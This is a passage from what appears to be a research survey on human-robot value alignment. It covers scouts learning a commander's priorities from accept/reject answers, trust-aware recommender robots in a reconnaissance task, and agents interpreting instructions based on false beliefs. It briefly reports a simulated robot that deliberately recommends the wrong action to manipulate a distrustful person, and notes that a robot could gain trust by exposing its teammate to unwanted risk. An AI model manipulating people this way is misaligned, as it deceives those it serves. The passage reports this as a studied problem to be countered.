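4. The scouts update their estimate of the weights.
5. The scouts move. A scout with an accepted proposal follows it as far as the terrain allows. A scout with a rejected one makes a new plan using the updated weights and starts on it without asking again.

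Yuan and colleagues allowed the scouts only one set of proposals per round. If the scouts could keep proposing until the commander agreed, the commander would in effect be controlling them directly.

The scouts choose their plan with a simple formula:

$$\tau^{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{\tau \in T}\; \bar\theta \cdot \bar f(\tau)$$

Here τ is a plan for the whole team, and T is a limited set of candidate plans, since there are far too many possible plans to check them all. f̄(τ) is a list of four numbers, one per goal, showing what the scouts expect to achieve by the end of the game if they follow the plan. They calculate it by averaging over simulated versions of the parts of the map they haven't seen. The scouts then multiply each number by their mean estimate of that goal's weight, given by θ̄, and add up the results.

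Because the score is a weighted sum, the scouts can plan using only the mean of their belief about the weights. This takes little computation, but it leaves them no record of how sure they are. They treat a weight that is still 0.25 after ten rounds of answers the same as the 0.25 they started with.

### From three answers to new weights

The scouts interpret each answer with the noisy-rational model. They assume that the commander compares the plans that include a proposal with the plans that leave it out, and accepts scout i's proposal with probability

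$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta_1\, \bar\theta \cdot f_i^{+})}{\exp(\beta_1\, \bar\theta \cdot f_i^{+}) + \exp(\beta_1\, \bar\theta \cdot f_i^{-})}$$

where f⁺ adds up the expected achievements of the candidate plans that include the proposal, f⁻ does the same for those that don't, and β₁ sets how reliable the commander is. The model assumes that the commander judges each proposal separately, so the probability of all three answers is the product of the three probabilities.

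An agent with a short list of hypotheses can update the probability of each one. The scouts instead hold a single estimate and move it in the direction that makes the commander's answers more likely. That direction is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which simplifies to

$$g(m) = \beta_1 \sum_{i=1}^{3} (m_i - p_i)\,(f_i^{+} - f_i^{-})$$

where m is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The new estimate is θ̄ + ηg(m), with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step. The scouts then adjust the result so that no weight is negative and the weights still sum to 1.

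The first bracket in the formula represents how surprising the answer was. If the scouts were 90% sure the commander would accept, an acceptance moves the weights only a fifth as far as if they had been 50% sure. The second bracket represents what the proposal gains and loses on each goal.

For a small example, take just two of the scouts at the start of the game, when all four weights are 0.25. Scout 1 wants to leave the direct route to inspect a circuit, and scout 2 wants to leave it to collect gold:

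| Proposal | Time | Bombs | Exploring | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout 1's detour | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scout 2's detour | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the gain from each detour cancels the loss of time, so the scouts predict a 0.5 probability that the commander will accept each one. The commander accepts the first and rejects the second. If β₁ is 1 and η is 0.2, the acceptance moves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of weight from time to bombs, and the rejection moves 0.1 from resources back to time. The new weights are 0.25 for time, 0.35 for bombs, 0.25 for exploring and 0.15 for resources. These weights suit a commander who will spend time on bombs but not on gold.

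### Learning from the answer not given

So far, the scouts have assumed that the commander judges each proposal on its merits, but a commander who knows that the scouts are learning may also choose answers to teach them. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where a listener also learns from the words a speaker could have used but didn't. For example, somebody who says they like warm coffee usually means that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot".

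The scouts apply the same reasoning to accepting and rejecting. They work out where each possible combination of answers would have moved their estimate, and assume that the commander prefers combinations that would have moved it closer to the true weights, θ*:

$$q(m) \propto \exp\!\left(-\beta_2 \,\lVert \bar\theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^{*} \rVert^2\right)$$

The parameter β₂ sets how consistently the commander teaches. Since the scouts don't know θ*, they use the result of their first update as a stand-in. The full update, which Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, derives step by step, is then

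$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2 \eta^2 \big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_{q}[g]\big)$$

The last term compares the lesson of the answers that the scouts received with the average lesson of all the answers they might have received. In the example, the commander could have answered in four ways, and the first update would have led to these weights:

| Answers | Time | Bombs | Exploring | Resources |
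|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept scout 1, reject scout 2 (given) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Accept both | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Reject both | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Reject scout 1, accept scout 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With β₂ at 2, the model gives the commander's actual answers a probability of 0.28 and each alternative 0.24. The extra step moves about another 0.08 of weight from resources to bombs, making the final weights about 0.25, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.07. After two answers, the scouts estimate that bombs matter about six times as much as gold.

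Because the first update stands in for the true weights, the scouts' current weights cancel out of the comparison, and the size of the extra step depends only on the proposals and the answers. When the commander accepts a proposal as the scouts fully expected, the first step hardly changes their estimate, but the extra step is as large as it would have been at the start of the game. A commander who approved everything out of habit would therefore keep pushing the weights towards whatever the scouts proposed.

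The benefit of the second level depends on whether people actually teach. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and tested it with human teachers. Each participant saw a small map with good, bad and neutral tiles and had to teach it to a program. At each step, they looked at the program's current estimate of the map and chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile. A program that also learned from the nine rejected arrows ended up closer to the true map than one that learned only from the chosen arrow. With a teacher that picked arrows at random, the advantage disappeared because the program treated random choices as deliberate.

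Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already argued that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is riskier than wrongly taking them literally. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes firmly that the grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. That conclusion is far too strong if the person was just on their way somewhere. A robot that takes the person literally draws only a weak conclusion, so it learns too little from a real teacher but is less likely to be badly wrong.

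Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a teaching-aware robot with a literal human in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof needs only two facts. First, with either kind of human, the robot that expects that kind does at least as well as the other robot. Second, a literal robot does at least as well with a human who teaches it as with one who doesn't.

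The next test used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would see what they did. Even with those who knew, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help either.

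The people in the two studies had different jobs, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the arrow experiment. The arrow teachers had a fixed menu, could see the program's estimates and were told to choose the most helpful option. The demonstrators were teaching while also earning points for their own route. The commander in the scout game is in between. The menu is fixed at eight combinations, so it is easy to work out what the commander passed over. But accepting a proposal also sends a scout along that path, and rejecting it leads to a replacement that the commander never approves. A cautious commander might accept a mediocre plan just to avoid that replacement, and the scouts would treat the acceptance as evidence about the weights.

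### Why the scouts propose their best plan

The scouts propose the plan they would carry out anyway, whereas a program that can choose its questions usually asks the one from which it expects to learn most. Yuan and colleagues explain that the most informative proposal is usually the one the scouts are least sure about, so a commander who saw it would get a poor impression of the scouts and a wrong idea of what they had learned. The scouts' best plan shows the commander what they currently believe. If bombs matter a great deal and all three proposals ignore suspicious circuits, the commander can see the mistake and correct it.

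*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) reports evidence for this worry in a different setting, where a robot arm shows a person two motions and asks which they prefer. Suppose the robot has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may pair a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. The robot learns the height from the answer, but the person thinks it still hasn't learned where to stack the dishes. In the paper's studies, such questions gave people no better idea of what the robot had learned than random questions did.

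However, Habibian and colleagues also found that a robot can learn quickly and still be understood. For example, it can show two motions that both stack the dishes, one staying low and the other starting high. A robot that chose such questions learned as quickly as one that chose questions only for the information they would provide, and people could follow its progress. This is harder for the scouts, because each shows a single path instead of a pair. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their proposals with more informative ones, so their experiment doesn't show how much learning the scouts gave up.

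### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues analysed the results of 135 participants, all students at two Californian universities, with 45 in each of three groups. The first group saw only the proposed paths. The second also saw a brief explanation of each proposal's main benefit, for example that the path was among the fastest 1% the scouts had considered. The third saw a full explanation, which added the drawbacks, such as less exploring, and described how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. After each round, participants rated how satisfied they were, and the scouts used the ratings to choose the form of later explanations.

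The study measured both the scouts' estimate of the commander's weights, which determined what the scouts did, and the commander's estimate of the scouts' weights, which participants gave every two rounds by setting four sliders. The scouts never saw the sliders, so a commander could understand the scouts well and still fail to teach them anything.

Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the scouts' estimate by calculating the rank correlation between the scouts' weights for the four goals and the commander's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rank the goals in the same order, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

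| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the commander's weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The four goals form six pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts put 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.5 correspond to 70% and 75%. The scouts therefore learned only a little from acceptances and rejections alone. They did clearly better with explanations, but still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

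The scouts used the same learning method in every group, and it ignored the explanations, so the improvement must have come from the commanders' answers. A path drawn on a half-hidden map doesn't show what it is meant to achieve, so a commander without an explanation may reject a path that serves the goal they care about. With an explanation, the commander knows which trade-off they are voting on. An agent's explanation can therefore make even a yes-or-no reply more informative.

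Full explanations had no significant advantage over brief ones here, and the game took about ten minutes longer with them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy to attend to the extra detail, or that the detail may not help much when there are only eight possible answers.

The full explanations did help commanders understand the scouts. From halfway through the game, commanders who received them estimated the scouts' weights better than either of the other groups. Commanders who received brief explanations did better than those who received none only at the end. Commanders who saw only proposals understood the scouts no better at the end than at the start, which counts against the idea that proposing the best plan is enough to reveal what the scouts believe. The success of the full explanations is less surprising, since participants in that group were told how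 the scouts' weights were changing.

The scouts' estimate improved little after about the first quarter of the game (roughly four rounds, or at most twelve answers), even though the ranking was still far from perfect. The experiment doesn't show why. One possibility is that once the estimate is roughly right, the best plan under the scouts' weights is also acceptable under the commander's, so further acceptances can't reveal how the two sets of weights differ.

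Explanations did not significantly affect how much participants trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so participants in every group had little reason to distrust them. Later studies of human-robot teams focus on trust.

### What the commanders were passing on

Yuan and colleagues gave each participant one of seven sets of weights at random and displayed it on the screen throughout the game. Four of the sets had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals and one valued everything except resources. Participants therefore had to convey numbers they could read, rather than their own priorities, through limited feedback. People with real priorities have to work out what they want while they answer, and they may change their minds or be swayed by a persuasive explanation. This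 is much less likely when a participant can check a proposal against the displayed weights.

The scouts also started with a fixed list of four goals that could matter. They had to learn only how much each one counted, which is far easier than discovering what a person cares about. If a commander had rejected a path because it put a scout in danger, the scouts would still have attributed the rejection to one of the four goals.

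*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* assumes that there is one correct set of weights, which the human knows and the robots have to learn. Two later studies of human-robot teams, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) and *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), instead give the human and the robot separate reward functions and examine what happens when the robot does or doesn't adopt the human's.

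The figures also depend on which students the researchers excluded. Of the 167 who passed the introductory test, 19 were removed for failing an attention check during the game. The researchers removed another 13 as outliers because of their alignment results: four from the proposal-only group, two from the brief-explanation group and seven from the full-explanation group. Removing people based on the outcome being measured can distort a comparison, particularly when one group loses more of them than another. The gap between 0.2 and 0.4 is probably too large for this to explain, but the smaller gap between 0.4 and 0.5 is less certain.

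All three groups played with scouts that used both levels of reasoning, so the experiment compares kinds of explanation and doesn't show whether learning from the answer a player didn't give helped. Yuan and colleagues also left for future work whether better estimates led to better missions. Better estimates might not have helped, because a wrong order among minor goals could leave the best route unchanged, while a small error in the weight of a dominant goal could send a scout past a bomb.

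### When a rejection means that the plan was hard to judge

The scouts interpret every rejection as evidence about the weights. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) consider another explanation, which is that the person couldn't tell whether the plan was good. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite of their code that would improve it, because checking it would take all day, and accept a small patch that they can read in a minute. Their model gives the probability of acceptance as

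$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)$$

Here ΔV is how much better the person thinks the proposal is than the current situation, and d is how different the two are. The function g converts d into the burden of evaluating the proposal, ρ sets how heavily that burden weighs on this person, and κ sets how decisively they respond. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

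Suppose a proposal d steps away is worth d more to the user, the burden grows as d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The user accepts a proposal one step away with probability 0.62, two steps away with 0.5 and three steps away with 0.18, although the most distant proposal is worth the most. An agent whose model left out the burden would take the rejections of distant proposals as a sign that the user didn't want what they offered.

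This may explain why explanations helped in the scout game. If they made proposals easier to judge, fewer rejections would have come from confusion. Neither study tested this directly.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a proposal the user will probably accept may be a poor way to learn about that user. To find out how burdensome a user finds evaluation, the agent has to propose something the user is more likely to reject than accept. In the example, the best such proposal is about three steps away. The agent learns little from a much closer proposal, because the burden is small for everybody, or from a much more distant one, because everybody rejects it.

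Their planner therefore looks two proposals ahead and considers how each possible response would change what it proposes next. In one simulated task, users had a hidden preference between two destinations but would probably accept either. Planners that proposed a destination immediately reached the preferred one in about 55% of runs. The two-step planner first proposed a less valuable stop on the way to one of them, used the response to guess the preference, and reached the preferred destination in 81.5% of runs. A version that also looked two proposals ahead, but ignored what it would learn from the first response, did no better than the planners that proposed a destination immediately.

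The average final value rose much less than accuracy, from 4.53 to 4.73, because the wrong destination was still worth 4 to the user and the right one 5. In a second task, where users found distant proposals very hard to evaluate, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best planner that looked only one step ahead. It had no advantage when distant proposals were easier to evaluate. All the users were simulated, and they followed the same formula that the planner used to interpret their answers.

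## Adapting to a teammate's priorities during a mission

The scouts in the exploration game carried out their own plans, which the commander could only approve or reject. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* and *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot gives advice and a human teammate decides what to do. The robot learns the teammate's priorities from those decisions. The studies also test whether a robot should adopt the values it has learned, as much of the work on learning values assumes.

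### The reconnaissance mission

Each participant plays a soldier who searches 40 buildings in a town, some of which hide gunmen. Before each search, a drone scans the building and reports the chance of a threat. Another machine, the recommender, then advises the soldier either to send in an armoured robot for protection or to enter without it. The robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health.

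The mission therefore has two competing objectives, saving health and saving time. If w is the weight that a participant puts on health, the weight on time is 1 − w, so the recommender has to learn only w. After each search, it receives the participant's choice, whether there was a threat, and a rating from 0 to 100 of how much the participant trusts its advice. The mission clock stops while participants give this rating.

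A rejection is easier to interpret here than in the scout game because there are only two actions, so a soldier who rejects one has chosen the other. In the scout game, a commander who rejected a path could have wanted any of many others.

### How trust enters the robot's model

A teammate may follow advice because they agree with it, or because they trust the robot and haven't thought about it. The recommender's model allows for both. It assumes that the teammate simply follows the advice with probability t, their current level of trust. Otherwise they decide for themselves, as the noisy-rational model describes, and may still end up doing what the robot recommended:

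$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q \qquad\qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1-t)(1-q)$$

Here q is the probability that the teammate would have chosen the recommended action on their own judgement.

In the model, a person's trust depends on how well the robot's past recommendations turned out. The average level of trust is α/(α + β). Each successful recommendation adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. A recommendation succeeds if it turns out at least as well for the teammate as the alternative would have, given what was in the building. The robot uses the trust ratings to estimate each person's starting values of α and β and how strongly their trust reacts to successes and failures.

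Bhat, Lyons and colleagues tested this account of trust in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), with 45 people who each searched 100 houses. Its predictions of trust were typically off by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people's trust closely followed the robot's record, some people distrusted the robot throughout, and others swung quickly between high and low trust. Because people differed so much, the later studies had every participant work with every version of the robot.

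The recommender also considers how its advice will affect trust, since a teammate who stops trusting it will ignore good advice later. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot arm that took trust into account. It moved bottles first and left a fragile glass until last, when people were less likely to intervene. Its team performed better than a team whose robot started with the glass because the glass was worth the most.

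Planning around trust can also lead to manipulation. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a similar mission with a person who tended to do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommended, so the robot recommended the wrong action to get the person to choose the right one. Guo and colleagues countered this by rewarding the robot for gaining trust. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences* drops this extra reward because, in its model, a distrustful teammate ignores the advice instead of reversing it. However, it claims to have solved the problem only when the robot's values match the teammate's, and two of the three robots in its experiments did not adopt the teammate's values.

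### Learning from two choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In the Bayesian version, the robot's belief assigns a probability to each possible reward function, which here means each possible health weight. After every choice, the robot updates these probabilities as the ship's agent did, and it uses the mean of the belief as its estimate of the weight.

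Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the costs they used in simulation, which are enough to work an example. Meeting a threat without protection costs 10 units of health, deploying the armoured robot costs 10 units of time, and the rationality parameter is 1. If the chance of a threat is d, deploying the armoured robot has a weighted cost of 10(1 − w), and entering without it has an expected cost of 10wd. A teammate who decides for themselves therefore deploys it with probability

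$$q_{\text{deploy}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-10\,[\,w(1+d)-1\,]\big)}$$

Suppose the robot considers only three health weights, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and initially treats them as equally likely, so its estimate is 0.5. At the first building, the drone reports a 90% chance of a threat. With a weight of 0.5, the average penalty is 4.5 for entering without protection and 5 for deploying the armoured robot, so the robot recommends entering without it. The teammate deploys it anyway, and there is a gunman inside. The robot's advice has failed, so the teammate's trust falls from 0.6 to, say, 0.5.

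The robot's estimate is now 0.64. At the second building, where the chance of a threat is 80%, it recommends the armoured robot, and the teammate accepts.

| Health weight | Probability at the start | Chance of rejecting the first advice | Probability after the rejection | Chance of accepting the second advice | Probability after the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
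| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The rejection raised the estimate from 0.50 to 0.64, but the acceptance raised it only to 0.66. In this model, a teammate who rejects advice must have decided for themselves, so the choice is good evidence of their priorities. A teammate who accepts may only have been following the robot. If trust had been 0.9 at the second building, the estimate would have stayed at about 0.64.

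This keeps the robot from giving too much weight to habitual approval, which could mislead the scouts. But the robot also learns less from each acceptance as its teammate comes to trust it more. The protection also depends on a good estimate of trust, and few people outside an experiment would rate their trust after every decision.

### When mismatched values cost trust

Bhat and colleagues first used simulated teammates to measure the effect on trust of a mismatch between the robot's weights and the teammate's. They gave these teammates trust patterns from participants in the 2022 study, then varied both sets of weights and the proportion of buildings with a threat.

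When threats were common, a cautious teammate lost trust in a risk-taking robot, and a risk-taking teammate lost trust in a cautious one. When threats were rare, trust stayed high for most mismatched pairs. A likely reason is that advice to enter an empty building without protection turns out well whatever the robot's priorities, so the teammate seldom notices the mismatch.

The researchers then compared a robot that adopted the weights it learned with one that kept equal weights on health and time. Teammates who cared more about time trusted both robots about equally. Those who cared more about health kept trusting the adaptive robot but lost trust in the fixed one, especially when threats were common.

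The costs explain this pattern. The armoured robot is worth deploying only if w(1 + d) exceeds 1. With equal weights, d would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. The fixed robot therefore had no reason to recommend protection for its own sake, even when a threat was almost certain. Its advice suited teammates who cared more about time but was bad for cautious ones.

### Three robots with human teammates

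The experiments with people compared three versions of the recommender:

| Robot | Weights it uses to predict the teammate's choices and trust | Weights it uses to choose its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Its own | Its own |
| Non-adaptive learner | The teammate's, as learned | Its own |
| Adaptive learner | The teammate's, as learned | The teammate's, as learned |

The first two robots have the same priorities but may still give different advice, because the second better predicts how the teammate will react. Including the second robot lets the researchers separate the effect of understanding a teammate's priorities from the effect of adopting them.

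*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences* tested the robots with 12 engineering students. Each student completed one mission with each of the three robots, in an order that varied between students. The robots began with no information about the students' priorities. Students followed the adaptive robot's advice most often and rated it the most trustworthy in a questionnaire after each mission.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment* used the same design in two larger experiments. In the first, with 30 students, the robots started with an informed estimate that the researchers had calculated from the 2022 participants' choices. This estimate leaned towards saving health, as most people did. In the second, with 24 students, the robots started by treating every health weight as equally likely. The table gives the average results.

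| | Informed start: non-learner | Informed start: non-adaptive learner | Informed start: adaptive learner | Uninformed start: non-learner | Uninformed start: non-adaptive learner | Uninformed start: adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
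| Intention to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the robots started uninformed, participants trusted the adaptive one much more than the other two. They also followed it more often and felt less frustrated. The robot that learned but didn't adapt did barely better than the one that didn't learn, so learning a teammate's priorities seems to have achieved little unless the robot also acted on them.

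When the robots had an informed start, adapting made no significant difference to trust, workload or the number of recommendations participants followed. The robots' priorities were already close to most participants', so there was little to correct. A good average estimate may therefore do as much for trust as personal adaptation. The non-learning robot with the informed start had a higher average trust rating than the adaptive robot that started from nothing, although different groups of students rated the two robots.

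Participants with the informed start were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future than on the non-learning robot. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive robot seem unpredictable. But during the mission, participants followed both robots' advice equally often.

These studies are not fully independent evidence. The chapter with the simulations also reports an experiment with 24 students, but its results are identical to those of the uninformed experiment here. The 24 may also include the 12 students from the first study, since the researchers wrote at the time that they were still collecting data.

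The contrast in the uninformed experiment may also be partly due to the poor alternatives. The two robots that kept their own priorities gave health and time equal weight, which few participants did. If their penalties resembled those in the simulation, they would have advised people to enter without protection almost everywhere. Adapting may look less impressive compared with a robot that has fixed but sensible priorities, as it did in the informed experiment.

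### Trust without better results

The researchers measured team performance as a weighted average of the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time, both as percentages. Participants set the weights with a slider before each mission, so the score reflected their own priorities. For example, a participant who put 0.7 on health and finished with 60% of the soldier's health and 20% of the time would score 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48.

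Performance did not differ significantly between the robots in either experiment. With the uninformed start, however, participants answering a workload questionnaire rated their own performance higher with the adaptive robot.

The University of Michigan, in *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), nevertheless announced that adaptation improved team performance. The average score was about six points higher with the adaptive robot than with the non-learner, but scores varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. An experiment with 24 people could also miss a real difference of that size, so the result doesn't show that adaptation had no effect on performance.

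Bhat and colleagues think performance was similar because participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. They could see the drone's estimate of the threat and how long a search would take with and without the armoured robot, so they behaved much the same whatever the recommender advised. The adaptive robot learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. If this is right, people trusted the robot more because it agreed with them, and its advice made little difference to the mission.

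A wrong model of the teammate can do more damage when the two have to coordinate. The soldier could ignore poor advice and still search the building properly, but a player who pursues a target jointly with a robot depends on what the robot does. Smith and Zhang studied such pursuits in a paper collected in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Their analysis covered 38 people who each played seven games. The researchers encouraged caution or risk-taking by telling players what penalties to expect, then paired them with a robot that was either right or wrong about their attitude to risk. When the robot was wrong, teams earned less and completed fewer tasks, and players trusted the robot less.

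### Whether the robot should match its teammate

Bhat and colleagues conclude that matching a teammate's values matters for trust mainly when the risk is high. The experiments with people support only part of this conclusion. In the 24-person experiment, 23 of the 40 buildings contained a threat, which the researchers treat as high risk. They did not run a low-risk mission for comparison, so only the simulation supports the claim that mismatches matter less when the risk is low.

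In the simulation, trust was also generally low when the robot and the teammate were both extremely cautious, even though their values matched. Bhat and colleagues explain that the robot chooses what is best on average, while the teammate judges it by what actually happens. Suppose both put a weight of 0.95 on health. Even if the drone reports only a 10% chance of a threat, the robot recommends protection, because deploying the armoured robot carries a penalty of 0.5 and entering without it carries an average penalty of 0.95. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, and the teammate counts the advice as a failure.

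Part of the problem is that the model scores a needless deployment and an unprotected encounter with a gunman as equally serious failures, even though this teammate loses 0.5 from the first and 9.5 from the second. Real people who care that much about safety might forgive a few wasted deployments. The 2022 study found that trust often fell after advice turned out badly, but it did not test whether very cautious people lose trust after unnecessary protection.

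Because of this case, Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between fully matching a teammate's values and not matching them at all, but they have not tested one. In the example, a robot that gave less weight to health would recommend protection less often and so appear to be right more often. It would gain trust by exposing its teammate to risks the teammate wanted to avoid.

Another reason they give for not always matching a person's priorities is that those priorities may not be the best ones for the team's task. The experiments cannot settle this, because they scored each mission by the participant's own priorities. A commander who needed the town searched by nightfall might judge the same missions differently.

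Most people put health first in the task that Bhat and colleagues chose, which made it easy to find a good starting estimate. If half of the participants had strongly favoured health and the other half time, an average would have suited almost nobody. In that case, the researchers expect that personal adaptation could help even when the robot starts with data about other people. They also note that learning several weights would take more computation, and that judging whether advice succeeded would be harder with more than two actions.

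The method also assumes that a teammate's priorities stay the same during the mission. A soldier who is running out of time may stop waiting for the armoured robot, and the recommender would gradually infer that the soldier had always cared less about health. Bhat told the university that the next step was to remove this assumption. *Learning What Matters Now* addresses the same problem with an agent that treats the weights as changing with circumstances and updates its belief about them from recent experience.

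## When the person misunderstands the agent

The soldier in the reconnaissance mission knew what the armoured robot could do and how long it would take. People often know much less about the agents they instruct, and a request based on a mistaken belief about the agent may poorly reflect what they want.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compared how people describe long tasks to human colleagues and to AI. Participants assumed that an AI unsure what they meant would pick one direction and continue without asking, so some added instructions for what it should do when unsure. This assumption is at least partly wrong, since Claude Code does stop to ask.

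People also make mistakes about the task itself. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined real sessions with programming agents and found that about 47% of users' instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes instructions that were merely incomplete, so it overstates how often users held a false belief. In the paper's main example, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it does not fix the error.

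### The tea and the ladder

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) shows how an agent can learn from an instruction based on false beliefs about the agent. In its example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's quickest plan is to use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The person wanted good tea but didn't say so, perhaps because it never occurred to them that the robot might use anything else. They do suggest that the robot fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, but they don't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

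The robot would get stuck at the third step if it followed the plan literally, and it would serve bad tea if it ignored the plan. But the plan makes sense given what the person believes, so the robot can simulate it as the person imagines it and find that the tea would contain good leaves. The robot can then look for its own way to get them, such as using an extending arm.

The result also includes facts that the person may not care about, such as the ladder standing by the cupboard. The robot has to find out which facts matter while asking as few questions as possible.

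### The goal alignment problem

A planning problem describes the world with facts that are true or false, such as "the tea is made". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every fact in the goal. An optimal plan is one with the fewest actions.

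The goal alignment problem has the following parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| $D^R, I^R$ | The robot's model of its actions, and the initial state | The robot cannot climb |
| $D^H, I^H$ | What the person believes about both | The robot can climb |
| $G^H$ | The goal the person states | The tea is made |
| $\pi^H$ | The plan the person suggests | The five steps with the ladder |
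| $G^*$ | The full goal, which is hidden from the robot | The tea is made with good leaves |
| $O$ | An oracle, which answers whether a single fact belongs to the hidden goal | The person's answers |

Write $T(\pi, I, D)$ for the state that results from carrying out plan π from initial state I according to model D. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan π for which

$$T(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad\text{but}\quad T(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

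The goal is misaligned if even one plan would do what the person said without doing what they wanted, whether or not the robot would ever choose that plan. The robot's task is to find a plan that achieves all of $G^*$, if one exists, with as few queries as possible.

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that

$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq T(\pi^H, I^H, D^H)$$

The first part means that the person wants what they asked for. The second means that everything they want is true in the state they expect their plan to produce, since otherwise they would not think the plan good enough. The hidden goal can therefore include only facts from the expected state, and the robot can ignore all others. If the robot can reach a state that contains all the expected facts, it doesn't need to ask, because those facts include everything the person wants.

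The hidden goal can also include things to avoid and requirements about how the robot does the job, both expressed as facts, such as "the shelf is not broken" and "the robot has used the ladder".

The oracle answers questions only about single facts because a general question such as "Is that all you want?" would probably fail. The person would never think to say that the tea should contain water, even though they could easily say whether they would mind if it didn't. Using the oracle also assumes that the person has already decided what they want.

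### Choosing the questions

The person's plan takes five steps, although by their own beliefs the robot could make some kind of tea in two. If the person plans sensibly, they probably had a reason for the extra steps. The robot therefore gives each fact f a probability based on how well it explains the plan's extra cost:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto \exp\!\big(-\beta\,\lvert C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi_f)\rvert\big)$$

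Here $C(\pi^H)$ is the cost of the person's plan, and $\hat\pi_f$ is the cheapest plan, according to the person's beliefs, that achieves both the stated goal and f. This is a version of the noisy-rational model, and β again sets how reliable the person is. With β = 1 and a simple version of the kitchen, the scores come out as follows:

| Fact in the expected state | Steps in the cheapest plan | Difference from the person's five | Score |
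|---|---|---|---|
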